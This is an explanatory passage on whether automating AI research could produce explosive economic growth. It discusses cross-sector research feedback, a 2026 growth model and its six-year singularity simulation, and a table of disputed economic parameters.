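Estimates of r for one industry at a time may leave out how progress in one industry speeds up research in another. Suppose the number of effective AI researchers is proportional to software quality times chip quality, and 1% more research effort eventually improves either one by 0.6%. If machines research only software, a 1% increase in effort leads to a further increase of 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the effect dies out. If they research both, a 1% increase leads to a further increase of 1.2%, then 1.44%, and growth explodes, even though research in either field alone would not have caused an explosion.

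Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, build a general model of this kind, in which research in each sector makes research in others more productive. In a second feedback loop, higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, a singularity follows within six years if machines do all software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors.

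Anton Korinek co-wrote this paper as well as the synthesis with Trammell, and the two are compatible. The synthesis used Bloom's estimate for the whole economy to show that automated research might not be enough, while the newer paper gives software research its own, faster rate of progress and lets the gains spread.

The six-year result depends on machines having already automated software research completely, and it extends trends from a period when chips, data and spending were all growing fast. Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Jones and Tonetti would agree, but they doubt that automation will advance that fast.

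### What economists know about the disputed numbers

| Disputed quantity | Why it matters | What is known in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between tasks | Sets how high output can rise while people keep some tasks | Recent estimates run from about 0.4 to 0.9, but they measure capital against labour in past data |
| Pace of automating the last tasks | Decides between centuries of steady growth and a late surge | No direct measurement |
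| Returns to research, r | Sets how much of production machines must do | 0.32 for the American economy, or 0.6 after correcting for researchers' ability; probably above 1 for AI software |
| Limits on parallel research | Could slow or prevent an explosion after full automation | Almost unstudied |
| Resource share of income | Sets when land and energy begin to slow growth | Below 5%, with no clear rise |

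The share of research that machines already do is also unsettled. Trammell and Korinek cite Tamay Besiroglu, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Neil Thompson, who found that capital's share in AI research is growing substantially and at an increasing pace. But that share includes computers that run people's experiments as well as machines that do researchers' work, so it doesn't show how much research AI does on its own.
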